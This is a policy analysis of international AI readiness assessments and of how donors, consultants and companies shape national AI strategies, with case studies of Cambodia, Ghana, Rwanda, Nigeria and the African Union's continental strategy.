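UNESCO's assessment gives some problems little attention. The introduction to the legal dimension mentions preventing companies from abusing a dominant market position, but no indicator covers competition law. Dependence on foreign suppliers comes up in only one sub-question, about whether companies buy domestic or imported AI services. No question deals specifically with police surveillance or with losing control of very capable AI systems. UNESCO encourages national teams to add anything they think useful, but officials are unlikely to add questions when they already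 have a hundred to answer.

RAM has no pass mark, and UNESCO insists that the aim is not to rank countries. But many of the statistics, such as the numbers of patents and data centres and the amount of code on GitHub, imply that more is better. A small country that shared computing power with its neighbours would still appear to have a gap, even though sharing might be wiser than building its own data centres. Other tools set the standard more openly. The *AI Readiness Assessment Guide* from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, invites countries to benchmark themselves against "global leaders".

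### Who pays for a RAM and who carries it out

Three funders pay for most RAMs. According to UNESCO, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, has supported three rounds covering 15 countries. Japan's projects cover 24, with a focus on Africa and small island states, and the European Commission is supporting another 18. That makes 57 countries if none appears twice. All use the same questionnaire, so a funder probably has little influence over what UNESCO asks and much more over which countries it assesses and when.

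UNESCO's standard plan has several steps, which its field offices can adapt to the country and the budget:

1. UNESCO chooses countries after consulting its own offices, after a request from a government, or both.
2. It seeks support from senior politicians and sets up a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally this includes UNESCO staff, several ministries, academics, civil society and a private-sector representative.
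3. A consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles its answers. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries.
4. A concluding workshop discusses a draft report with a wider group. UNESCO also uses it to present another of its tools, the Ethical Impact Assessment, so that the team can consider adopting it.
5. UNESCO publishes the final report with a roadmap, designed "in consultation with" the country.

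UNESCO describes the consultant as independent. In its plan for the field offices, which deliver the project, UNESCO does not specify who signs the consultant's contract. It is also unclear how much of the roadmap the government wrote, since "in consultation with" could mean that it wrote most of the document or that it commented on a finished draft.

In practice, the arrangements vary by country. Uganda's lead national expert was Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads the AI lab at Makerere University, according to the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Artificial Intelligence*. Namibia's national research commission produced the country's report with UNESCO and Japanese support, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). In Ukraine, the EU is funding the assessment, UNESCO is leading it and a consulting firm, PMCG, is carrying it out.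 PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* lists "international organizations and development partners" as members of the steering committee, which validates the project's main stages. Organisations that might fund the follow-up work can therefore help approve the assessment.

Locally written assessments can also repeat old ideas. A critic in The Namibian's *Why Namibia’s AI future won’t be found in a report* complained that many of the recommendations repeated those of an earlier national task force. Namibia had been planning an AI institute, better digital skills and stronger infrastructure for three or four years. The overlap suggests that UNESCO's assessment matched what Namibians had already said they wanted, which can count in its favour. It also suggests that Namibia needed money and staff for its existing plans more than another diagnosis.

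### Cambodia, from question to recommendation

UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the assessment was done. Starting in November 2024, the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology (CADT) led the work together with UNESCO and the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications. CADT drafted preliminary answers and proposed which of 21 public institutions should answer which questions. The telecommunications ministry, which is responsible for AI governance, received 137 questions, while the education ministry received 59, the justice ministry 14 and the interior ministry seven. The telecommunications ministry therefore had the largest part in describing how well Cambodia governed AI.

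Officials also received a slideshow about UNESCO's Recommendation and a set of model answers from Chile's RAM. Model answers save time, and Cambodia had a preliminary version of its own in less than two months. But officials who read Chile's answers first may describe Cambodia's problems in the same terms.

The national AI strategy is the clearest example of a question leading to a recommendation. UNESCO asks whether the country has one. The assessment found that Cambodia did not, although the telecommunications ministry was on its second draft and had consulted experts through the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific. The first recommendation was to finish the strategy, with clear priorities, separate mandates for each ministry, and indicators of progress that the public can check, and to start carrying it out in 2025–26.

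The ministry was already writing the strategy, so RAM did not put it on the agenda. RAM may have changed the strategy's contents, and it gave the ministry an outside endorsement to show colleagues. It also helped identify a political problem, competition between ministries with overlapping functions. A ministry might find it hard to write this about itself, and political tensions had delayed some of the answers.

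The recommendation lists UNESCO first among potential partners, and another suggests working with a UN coalition that UNESCO co-leads. An organisation that diagnoses a need for services it provides has a reason to find that need, although UNESCO knows the subject and a ministry short of specialists may well want its help. UNESCO says openly that RAM results help it plan its own support to governments.

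A second example is more favourable to outside assessment. UNESCO asks whether data protection standards differ between public and private bodies. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry was drafting a data protection law, and the assessment found that the draft applied only to private bodies and contained no scheme to compensate people after a data breach. The report pointed out that UNESCO's Recommendation calls for privacy protection in both sectors. The ministry had helped to run the assessment, and it printed the report with this criticism included. The government's exemption might more easily have gone unchallenged in a purely domestic review.

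#### What local participants changed

More than 120 people from government, universities, business and civil society reviewed a draft at a workshop in February 2025 and then had two weeks to comment. Their requests included an implementation plan for the strategy, regular evaluation, laws to protect children online, easier procurement and an AI resource centre for start-ups.

Several of these requests resemble the final recommendations, but it is hard to know whether the workshop influenced them, because the report lists what participants wanted but not which passages changed as a result. RAM already had questions about implementation plans and evaluation, so participants may simply have agreed with the questionnaire.

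The resource centre looks more like a local addition, because no RAM indicator concerns one, but it may also have come from an existing project. CADT and France's development agency had already studied the feasibility of shared computing infrastructure for AI and science, and the report's summary presents the centre as a way to improve access to computing. Participants may have wanted a centre for start-ups and received one that fitted that project. Readers could see what changed if UNESCO published the workshop draft alongside the final text.

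The forewords raise doubts about who was writing. Those signed by Cambodia's minister and a UNESCO official are the same text, so the minister thanks his own country for inviting UNESCO and writes that "it was a pleasure working with the Government of Cambodia". This is probably an editing mistake, but apparently neither side caught it.

#### From recommendation to action

In May 2026 Cambodia's national contact point added the assessment to the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, where it is listed as a policy initiative in its own right under the title *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). The best way to find out whether the recommendations changed the strategy would be to compare the second draft with the final text.

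Bangladesh's government released a draft national AI policy for public comment after its RAM. A draft of the RAM was already circulating in April 2025. The government's ICT division, UNESCO and UNDP helped launch the final report that November, according to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025). DigiBangla Tech News' *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* notes that the draft policy connects Bangladesh to UNESCO's Recommendation and to OECD, Council of Europe and Southeast Asian frameworks. The policy had an earlier version, so the assessment cannot be the sole reason for it.

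Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment* identifies weak implementation arrangements as the new draft's main problem. The agency the draft relies on is not yet operating, and nobody has drafted the act of parliament that the oversight committee needs. Bangladesh also drafted a strategy with detailed roadmaps in 2019–20 but implemented almost none of it. UNESCO's follow-up questions cover these matters, including who leads implementation and whether there is a budget, but asking them did not lead to a working agency.

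### UNDP's assessments and the OECD toolkit

UNDP's equivalent is the Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA). UNDP says it covers how well the government creates conditions for AI, how well the government can use AI itself, and ethics. AILA gives more weight than RAM to AI in public services and to officials' ability to use it. Its ethics part follows UNESCO's norms, so a government that has already completed a RAM would not get a fully independent second opinion from an AILA.

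UNDP normally works with a government or a local institute. Montenegro's Ministry of Public Administration co-wrote the country's report, according to UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024). In Viet Nam, UNDP worked with the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, according to UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025).

UNDP also provides some of the help that its assessments might recommend. Its *Seeing Around the Bend* describes an "AI Sprint" of more than 60 projects in over 40 countries, which includes AILAs, national AI strategies, help with governance and training for officials. As with UNESCO, this is useful because a ministry that learns it lacks skilled staff can get training from the same organisation. A ministry that needs something outside UNDP's range, such as a stronger competition authority, may find it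 harder to get help.

In July 2026 UNDP reviewed the 26 AILAs it had completed since 2024 and redefined readiness. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) starts from the fact that AI often arrives before a government is "ready" for it, through procurement, suppliers' platforms and projects in particular sectors. UNDP therefore treats readiness as a diagnosis to make after adoption has begun, to find the conditions holding a country back and where it is becoming dependent on suppliers.

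Asking what is already happening in a health ministry improves on the older idea of AI readiness because it would lead an assessor to read the ministry's contracts rather than the national strategy. The contracts might show that a hospital system cannot move patients' records to another supplier. That problem could matter more to the ministry than the lack of an ethics commission, and it would also be more awkward to publish. UNDP did not rank the countries or treat them as a representative sample, so its review can identify recurring problems but cannot establish how common they are across poorer countries.

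The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is developing an AI Policy Toolkit to help governments design and carry out AI policy in line with its AI principles. In March 2026, officials from 12 African countries attended a workshop in Nairobi that will contribute to the toolkit, with panels on farming, language models and regulation. Kenya's government co-hosted the workshop, and France's development agency and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office helped fund and organise it. The OECD concluded that most African governments could often start by strengthening existing laws instead of passing a comprehensive AI act, which is sensible advice for a ministry with few lawyers.

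One of the OECD's examples of good practice is Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, which Britain supports through AI4D. It may well deserve inclusion, as it has helped to create benchmarks for over 100 African languages. Still, when a funder helps to pay for a workshop, its own projects can easily end up among the lessons drawn from it. An equally good project with no international funder would have had more trouble being represented at the workshop.

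### Do governments ask for these assessments?

UNDP says it carried out the AILAs "in response to government demand and UNDP country-level programming priorities", so its own plans also helped determine where it worked.

Some evidence suggests that governments want these assessments. The Cambodian report credits the telecommunications minister with taking the initiative on RAM, and officials in 21 institutions spent time on the work. In Mongolia, the government and UNDP conducted the AILA jointly, according to UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025). Governments that saw no value in an assessment could have cooperated much less.

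Other evidence points to supply by donors and UN bodies. Cambodia's report also states that the country "was selected" for RAM, in the same sentence that thanks it for its invitation. UNESCO's standard plan does not require a request from the government. Japan's funding is mainly for Africa and small islands, so a government's chance of getting a RAM depends partly on where the country is. Malawi has had both assessments. ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem* reports on a workshop to validate its RAM, and UNDP has carried out an AILA there too. This may be because two ministries wanted different things, or because two UN bodies each had a product to offer.

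Agreeing to a free assessment is weak evidence of demand, because the donor pays for the consultant, the minister gets a launch event, and the recommendations do not bind anyone. A government would give stronger evidence by asking for an assessment before being offered one, or by paying part of the cost. UNESCO and UNDP could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing governments' dated requests and the number of governments that declined an offer. Until then, it seems fair to conclude that most governments were willing, but it is unclear whether an assessment was what they most wanted from a donor.

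### Why global indices fit African states poorly

An index scores a country's readiness, usually using data that others have collected. In *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa*, Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested how well such indices covered the African Union's 55 members, counting a country as covered if the index had even one indicator for it. Stanford's AI Index covered 16 African states, and an index from the networking company Cisco covered one. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covered 52.

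The Oxford Insights assessment appeared to have good coverage, but some of its data was missing. One indicator, on open data, came from a source that covered just 23 African states, and countries without data received a zero. If a country scores 60 on each of three indicators and has no data for a fourth with equal weight, its average is 60 when the fourth is left out but 45 when it is counted as zero, so the missing data makes the country appear less ready.

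The choice of source can cause similar problems. Oxford Insights used a university ranking to judge the quality of engineering degrees, and the only African universities in that ranking were South African and Egyptian. A rival ranking that relied more on research statistics included universities from five African countries in its top 1,000.

Diallo and colleagues then compared some of the scores with countries' laws and policies. Mauritius had the highest score in Africa, 53.38 out of 100, and did fairly well on data and infrastructure, but they found weaknesses in its data protection rules that the index had missed. Kenya ranked 90th in the world, with 40.36, and they thought its score for government understated its political effort to create good conditions for AI. These judgements come from four case studies, including Egypt and Angola, so they cannot show that the index is wrong about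 Africa as a whole. The treatment of missing data is a more general fault because it would affect poorly documented countries anywhere.

Diallo and colleagues wanted more detailed reviews of individual countries, which is roughly what RAM and AILA provide. RAM also handles missing data better, since UNESCO lets teams use local figures even if they are not fully comparable with other countries'. Cambodia needed this flexibility because many of RAM's recommended sources had no relevant Cambodian data.

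### What earlier assessments changed

Donors were assessing governments on matters such as corruption and schools long before AI. In 2014, AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, asked officials and development practitioners which outside assessments had influenced reform. More than 6,000 people from 126 low- and middle-income countries took part. In *The Marketplace of Ideas for Policy Change* (2015), Parks, Rice and Custer found that assessments had more influence when they fitted what a country's leaders already wanted to do. Masaki and Parks later analysed the same survey and found that diagnoses of a single country tended to influence policy more than comparisons between countries.

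The survey recorded what people remembered and believed, and someone who had worked on an assessment might overrate its importance. The survey's findings can apply to AI only by analogy. If they do apply, RAM and AILA are the kind of assessment most likely to influence governments, but mainly by helping ministers do what they already intended. Cambodia's strategy fits this pattern. An assessment would then be less likely to persuade an unwilling government to restrain its own use of AI.

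The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports show that comparisons can also influence governments, at least when they produce a ranking that newspapers print. The Bank launched the series in 2003 and eventually ranked 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to start a company, get a building permit, pay taxes and so on. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded to being ranked in public, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to improve their position. India's government made a higher rank an explicit goal, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one.

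The Bank could not order any of these reforms, but it chose what to measure, and governments that wanted a better rank worked first on what it measured. The Bank therefore came close to setting their agenda without attaching any conditions.

It is less clear how much business itself changed. *Doing Business* mostly recorded what the rules required of a standard, imaginary company. *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the official times for procedures with the times real firms reported, and found little relationship between them. Where the official process was very slow, many firms got through much faster, often because they had a deal with an official. A government could therefore shorten the official procedure and rise in the rankings without making much difference to firms.

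The people who compiled the ranking also came under pressure. In 2021 an outside law firm, WilmerHale, reported that Bank leaders had pushed them to improve China's result in the 2018 edition. China ranked 78th but would have ranked 85th on the unaltered data. The firm found irregularities in the 2020 edition too, affecting Saudi Arabia and other countries. The Bank ended the series in September 2021.

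A government can improve its apparent readiness by adopting a document. UNESCO and UNDP reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by declining to rank countries, and other organisations publish AI rankings. FCDO's decision to judge part of AI4D by countries' scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI creates a similar risk, because the funder and its grantees now also benefit when a score rises.

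### South Africa's missing strategy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Readers then found that some of its academic references were fake. *Ubiquity AI on the withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft National Artificial Intelligence*, a company's commentary by kaveerbeharee, counts at least six citations fabricated by AI among the draft's 67. Some of these attributed research to people who had never written it. The government withdrew the draft on 26 April, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

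In August the World Bank published its main annual report, *World Development Report 2026* (World Bank, 2026), on how countries can adapt AI to local needs. Its argument doesn't depend on which countries have a national AI strategy, but it includes a map of those that do, and the local press noticed that South Africa was not on it. The headline *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* (McLeod, 2026) presented the omission as a result of the withdrawal of the country's AI policy.

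The map correctly records which governments have a strategy, but it is a poor guide to which governments can deal with AI. South Africa lost a document in April, but nothing else changed. It still had a data protection law, a national centre for AI research and the policy framework it had published in 2024, all of which the OECD lists in its review. The OECD put South Africa in a separate category for countries that have a framework but are still developing a strategy. Adding this category takes only one more row in a table and is much more informative.

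South Africa's draft was not quite a strategy. *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment* distinguishes a strategy, which sets direction, from a policy, which defines rules and gives particular bodies authority to enforce them. On this view, South Africa was attempting something more ambitious than many of the countries on such maps. Because the document was only a draft for comment, a careful compiler might have left it out even if its references had been genuine.

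The affair exposed a weakness in the department that wrote the draft. It also showed public consultation working, since outsiders checked the text and the government withdrew it within about two weeks. In a count of strategies, this is a failure, but it would have been a success if the government had adopted the policy without anyone checking the references.

Counts of national AI strategies can be wrong even where there is no scandal. Munga and Quansah included Namibia among the countries that had published a strategy or policy by early 2025. A year later, Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), who work at the Namibian commission responsible for the strategy, described the strategy as still in development. Zimbabwe's strategy counts in full even though it has no dedicated budget.

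A more useful map would show which strategies have funding, a responsible body and some evidence of results. That would take more work than checking whether a strategy document exists, but UNESCO already asks about all three in every Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) assessment.

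## Who drafts the national AI strategy

In lower-capacity states, the ministry named on a national AI strategy often shares the writing with donor staff, consultants and companies. How much a funder can change the strategy depends largely on when it joins. Donor-supported drafting usually has seven steps, although governments combine some and repeat others.

| Step | Who usually holds the pen | What a funder can change |
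|---|---|---|
| Request | A minister or senior official | Whether officials think of asking, through earlier training and visits |
| Terms of reference | The ministry and the funder | The scope, the deadline and the questions to answer |
| Choice of consultant | Whoever pays, normally with the ministry's agreement | Whose experience and models go into the first draft |
| Workshops | Consultants or donor staff take the notes | Who attends and which subjects get a session |
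| First draft | Consultants and a few officials | Structure, wording and the order of priorities |
| Validation | Officials and invited outsiders comment on the draft | Additions, deletions and emphasis |
| Cabinet approval | Ministers | Very little in the text, but a funder can offer to pay for some parts |

*Terms of reference* are the written instructions for what a consultant must produce. They get little attention, but they can determine much of what the consultant recommends. A consultant asked how the country can become an AI hub is unlikely to reply that the government should strengthen its competition authority first.

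The first draft matters because people at a validation workshop respond to the text in front of them. They may object to a recommendation or ask for another, but they seldom propose a different set of chapters.

### GIZ's account of its method

*The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024), published by Germany's development agency, GIZ, is one of the fullest accounts of how a donor supports AI policymaking. It covers seven countries where GIZ's FAIR Forward programme operates. Six of its seven authors worked for FAIR Forward, so it is mostly a donor's view of its own projects, though they also interviewed officials.

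GIZ's involvement can begin before a ministry asks for help. In late 2021 FAIR Forward trained officials from its partner countries. About 20 of them then founded the GIZ-supported Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which launched in Cape Town in March 2022. By then Rwanda had already requested help with a policy. Ghana's ministry decided in 2021 to write a strategy, so it is hard to tell whether the training influenced that decision.

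Anthony and colleagues advise governments to start by analysing their country's strengths and weaknesses, and to find "champions" in government who will push the policy forward. A small core group should write the draft. Mid-level officials have the time and technical knowledge to contribute, while ministers need regular briefings. In Ghana and Kenya, retreats of two or three days outside the capital produced much better comments than email did. The process should take about 27 months: 12 for drafting, nine for validation and six for approval.

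Most of this is sensible advice for any policy, but it also shows how a funder can influence a strategy without drafting any of it. A donor that looks for champions helps decide which officials gain importance, and one that pays for a retreat may have a say in who attends. Anthony and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend publishing fair criteria for who takes part, to reduce the risk that one group captures the process. However, their pages on Rwanda and Ghana contain no such criteria.

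GIZ doesn't always push for a strategy. As Kenya's elections approached, people in government, universities and industry judged it a bad time to start one, so GIZ supported a practical guide for AI developers instead. Kenya began work on its national strategy in April 2024, with help from Germany, the EU, Canada's IDRC and Britain's FCDO.

### Rwanda

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation requested an AI policy in early 2020, according to GIZ's timeline, and drafting began that July. The consultant was The Future Society, a non-profit think tank. The Future Society said in a session description for the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020) that it had analysed countries' AI strategies for a World Bank programme and was starting to advise governments, mainly in poorer countries, on writing them.

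According to the same description, Rwanda's government had engaged The Future Society "with implementation by GIZ FAIR Forward". Anthony and colleagues call it a "service contractor". Neither phrase makes clear who signed the contract or who could reject a draft. This matters because a consultant whom GIZ pays to write for a Rwandan ministry has two clients, and they may disagree.

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation reports in *The National AI Policy* (2023) that more than 120 people took part in eight workshops. According to GIZ, six of these were validation workshops for the public sector, and the other two brought together people from different sectors. The drafters also interviewed at least 35 Rwandan specialists. Companies and universities therefore had some say early on, but officials dominated the later stage, when there was a text to change.

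It is also unclear whether to count one of the organisations involved, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, as Rwandan, foreign or both. The ministry names itself and the country's utilities regulator as the policy's developers, with support from GIZ, The Future Society and the centre. Anthony and colleagues instead describe the centre as a joint leader. The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, launched the centre with the ministry in 2020 and calls it "the Forum's Centre" in *Rwanda's AI strategy*.

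The policy then gave the centre many tasks, including setting up a task force on data sharing, producing an annual AI readiness index and writing guidelines for buying AI. In *TechHub Chronicles* (2025), Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation reports that the Gates Foundation has also committed $7.5 million to an AI hub that the centre hosts. The centre may be the best-qualified body in Rwanda, and a policy that assigned its tasks to nobody would be worse. Still, drafters who expect to carry out a policy have a reason to include tasks that suit them.

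GIZ's involvement is less visible. The ministry recommends that Rwanda join "platforms" that shape responsible AI, and lists GIZ among its examples, along with the OECD and UNESCO.

Even so, Rwandan institutions shaped the policy. The regulator wrote the accompanying ethics guidelines, and a small group from the ministry and the centre took the text through to cabinet approval in April 2023. Anthony and colleagues think that without this group, the draft might "have gathered dust". The cabinet has also been free to go beyond the policy. The policy proposed a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry, but the government has since created a National AI Agency, which will also promote investment, according to Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*.

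### Ghana

Ghana offers the best evidence on who wrote each part, because two versions of its strategy are available. The first dates from a project that GIZ supported in 2022. The second is dated December 2025, after a change of government. Just Security reports that the cabinet approved the strategy in February 2026.

According to GIZ's timeline for the first version, a technical working group formed in January 2022, drafting began in February, and a draft existed by June. On 11 August The Future Society, again the consultant, organised a workshop for ministries to review the recommendations (*Cross-ministerial consultation workshop for Ghana's National AI Strategy*, 2022). The text was finished in October. But the government didn't adopt it, and in February 2025 a new minister promised a review.

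In *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation is unusually open about who did the work. Apart from the ministry's leaders, it names 14 people on the project: five from GIZ, five from The Future Society, three from Ghana's Data Protection Commission and one from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital policy across the continent. Only three of the 14 worked for the Ghanaian state, though some of the GIZ and Future Society staff may well be Ghanaian. The ministry also lists Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among the many organisations consulted.

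#### What survived the review

The 2023 version has 31 recommendations under eight headings. *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), by Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, keeps all 31 under the same headings and mostly in the same words, despite a new president, a new minister and three years of delay. This is good evidence that the first draft matters, although the recommendations may also have survived because Ghanaians had asked for them.

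The review mostly added to the draft. The final version has 73 recommendations, including a few duplicates, and many of the new ones are more ambitious and more nationalist than the old. The government now wants a National AI Fund that starts with 5 billion cedis, a private Ghanaian laboratory to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), and ten Ghanaian AI companies worth over $1 billion each. It also plans GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data. All agencies would have to use it, partly so that officials don't send confidential information to foreign AI systems.

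GIZ and Britain both supported the final version, but neither had an obvious reason to request GhanaChat, so it probably came from the government or its Ghanaian advisers. UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025), which Thompson Kwarkye wrote before the review was complete, had found Ghana "accommodative" towards foreign technology powers, so GhanaChat may mark a change of direction.

Local advisers can have interests too. The final version of the strategy credits minoHealth AI Labs, a company the drafters had consulted in 2022, among its supporters. A rule that every agency must use "locally created AI solutions" could be worth a lot to Ghanaian AI companies. It is unclear who proposed the rule, and the question deserves as much attention as it would if the company were American.

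One addition probably reflects UNESCO's influence. The 2023 summary called for a "responsible, inclusive, and sustainable" approach to AI and didn't mention UNESCO. The final version adds "fully aligned with the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI" to the same sentence. By then Ghana was working with UNESCO on a readiness assessment funded by the European Commission. The assessment's first question is whether the government plans to implement that Recommendation. Ghana had agreed to the Recommendation in 2021, so UNESCO was hardly imposing a foreign policy on it. But comparing the two versions shows that the commitment entered the text only after UNESCO had started work.

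#### What validation missed

The final version also recommends increasing Ghana's energy capacity roughly three- to tenfold each year (half to one order of magnitude). Even the lower rate would multiply capacity a hundredfold in four years. An energy official would surely have questioned this, which suggests that some additions received little checking.

Ghana's work on education shows the limits of workshops. Anthony and colleagues praise the discussions of education as "particularly robust", and explain that most participants could relate to the subject because they had been through the school system. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026), in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, reviewed the final strategy and found it weak on teacher training, assessment and the part teachers would play in governing AI in schools. They also found images that looked AI-generated with no visible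 label. Experience as a pupil is a poor substitute for experience as a teacher, and including more teachers in the workshops might have produced a better chapter.

### Zimbabwe

UNESCO's role in drafting Zimbabwe's strategy is harder to trace. It pledged help in July 2025, when the draft was nearly complete, so there was probably little left for it to do except comment and help with validation. Its earlier readiness assessment may have mattered more, because it helped describe the problems the strategy was meant to solve.

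Just Security points to an apparent contradiction in the final text, in which the government promises "computational sovereignty" but also plans "strategic technology alliances" with foreign partners. Attributing the first phrase to Zimbabwe and the second to UNESCO would be a guess, because a government that cannot afford its own computing centres might want both, and one official could easily have written both phrases.

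The foundation that paid for UNESCO's help was further removed from the drafting than UNESCO and may never have seen a draft. But readers cannot check whether it has other interests in Zimbabwean AI policy unless it is named. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a plausible candidate because it is American and has funded many of UNESCO's readiness assessments, but this too is a guess. UNESCO could settle this by naming the foundation and publishing the July 2025 draft alongside the final text.

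### Nigeria

In Nigeria, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop for the national AI strategy, before the strategy had taken shape. Google later committed $2.1 million to help carry it out. Just Security regards this as corporate capture, in which companies gain control over the policy of the government that should regulate them. It argues that the language of development hides the conflict of interest by making Google's money look like aid.

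The government, by contrast, promises to "rebalance power structures" and maintains that "locally developed AI solutions" will suit Nigeria better than models imposed from outside. Just Security finds this hard to reconcile with the companies' role. But the claim about local development concerns AI products, not who writes policy. Nigeria can consult Google on its strategy and still prefer to buy Nigerian software. The government's claim is therefore compatible with the companies' role, but it doesn't disprove the charge of capture.

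Nigerians contributed to the text. FCDO lists Nigeria among the countries where researchers with AI4D grants helped with the drafting, so some of the local expertise had British and Canadian funding.

The best evidence of capture is the Google report that "guided" the strategy, since Google sells the cloud services that the report recommends. Just Security also objects that the strategy's map of Nigeria's AI sector classifies Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems" without properly accounting for them as companies subject to Nigerian law. This is weaker evidence, because the labels have no legal effect and Nigeria's data protection law applies to foreign companies regardless of their classification.

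A strategy cannot exempt Google from anything, so Just Security overstates its power in comparing the process to letting regulated companies co-author the framework that will govern them. But officials who later write binding rules may well start from the strategy, and by then its assumptions about cloud computing could seem settled. Google's fund could add to this effect. The sum is small for Google but may be large compared with what the ministry can spend, and the activities it supports will probably happen first.

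"Capture" seems too strong a word for what the evidence shows about the strategy as a whole, but suspicion of it is reasonable on cloud policy. The ministry could address that suspicion by publishing what it wrote about cloud services before the workshop.

### Telangana and Ethiopia

GIZ also supported a much narrower document, a set of AI procurement guidelines for the Indian state of Telangana. State officials joined GIZ's training programme, which asked each government to choose a subject to study in depth. They chose procurement because their existing rules for buying IT didn't deal well with AI. More than a dozen departments then attended a workshop that led to a first draft of the guidelines. Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, was GIZ's contractor.

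The draft recommends a new agency that would define the problem and assess the risks before a department buys an AI system. An ethics committee would review the agency's report, and the supplier would later have to submit a proof of concept for testing. GIZ had brought the officials together to discuss AI, but they picked a problem from their own work. Choosing a problem this way may be easier with guidelines than with a national strategy, which has to include something for every ministry.

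Telangana had its own potential conflict of interest. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, helped lead the work, and its members could bid for the contracts. Public comment would be a useful check, but Anthony and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it took place. They write in one chapter that the state had published the final draft online for a month of comments, and in another that it was still about to do so.

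A strategy written without outside money would make a good comparison, but it is hard to be sure that any particular strategy was. Indonesia launched its national strategy in 2020 and joined GIZ's network only in 2024, so GIZ probably had no part in the original text, though other donors might have. Ethiopia is a closer match for the African cases. The Ethiopian AI Institute, a state body, wrote the national policy under its legal mandate, and the Council of Ministers endorsed it in 2024. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes this process without mentioning a donor, but it doesn't discuss who paid.

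Ethiopia's experience suggests that local drafting guarantees neither neutrality nor originality. The country's AI institute develops and sells AI products, and its mandate also covers regulating private AI research and development, so it helps write the rules for possible competitors. The AI law it is now drafting closely follows the EU's approach, even though no European agency appears to be writing the text.

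### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU) began work on a continental AI strategy in 2019, when ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh asked for a working group to study, among other things, a common African stance on AI. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021. Little more emerged until May 2022, when news came that an AU expert panel and the AU's development agency were overseeing a draft. Yilma and Wodajo could not establish whether this was the same project or a separate one.

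In March 2024 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, hosted a dialogue on AI with AU officials and the strategy's drafters. The organisers described it as a chance to share information and best practices that would "inform the development" of the strategy. African communications ministers approved the text in June and the AU's Executive Council approved it in July, according to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*.

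Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the strategy was largely produced between April and July 2024, and that the process seems to have been rushed and opaque. The AU had a deadline because UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted that September. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told the Executive Council that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" for a common African position in those talks.

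That was a legitimate reason to hurry, but hurrying was a poor way to find a position that 55 members truly shared. The text shows signs of haste. Its examples of good practice include an AI law that Canada had not passed and an AI regulation that Britain had not formally introduced.

Anthony and colleagues give a slightly different history, in which the AU developed a conceptual framework in 2023 and based the strategy on it. If so, some of the ideas were older than Yilma and Wodajo imply, and the rush may have affected the writing more than the ideas. The charge of opacity is stronger, because Yilma and Wodajo specialise in this area and still could not work out how the 2022 draft related to the earlier working group.

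They also doubt that the result expresses a distinctly African vision, since much of it follows principles from Western intergovernmental organisations. The African Union (AU) does frame its aims in African terms. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes AI as a "strategic asset" for achieving Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. The OECD dialogue in March gave outsiders a chance to influence how the drafters pursued those aims, but their attendance does not show that they changed anything. A draft from February 2024 would help show whether they did, because any OECD language already in it could not have come from the dialogue.

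The African Union asks its members to "domesticate" its continental AI strategy by writing national strategies that follow it. An organisation that influences the continental strategy can therefore affect national ones in countries where it has never funded anything.

### What disclosure would let an outsider check

Governments and donors already hold most of the documents that would answer these questions. The ministry's original request, with its date, would show whether a donor proposed the strategy first. The terms of reference would show which subjects the consultant had to cover. The contract would show who paid, how much, and who had the right to accept or reject the draft. For Rwanda, these three documents would resolve most of the uncertainty about The Future Society's role.

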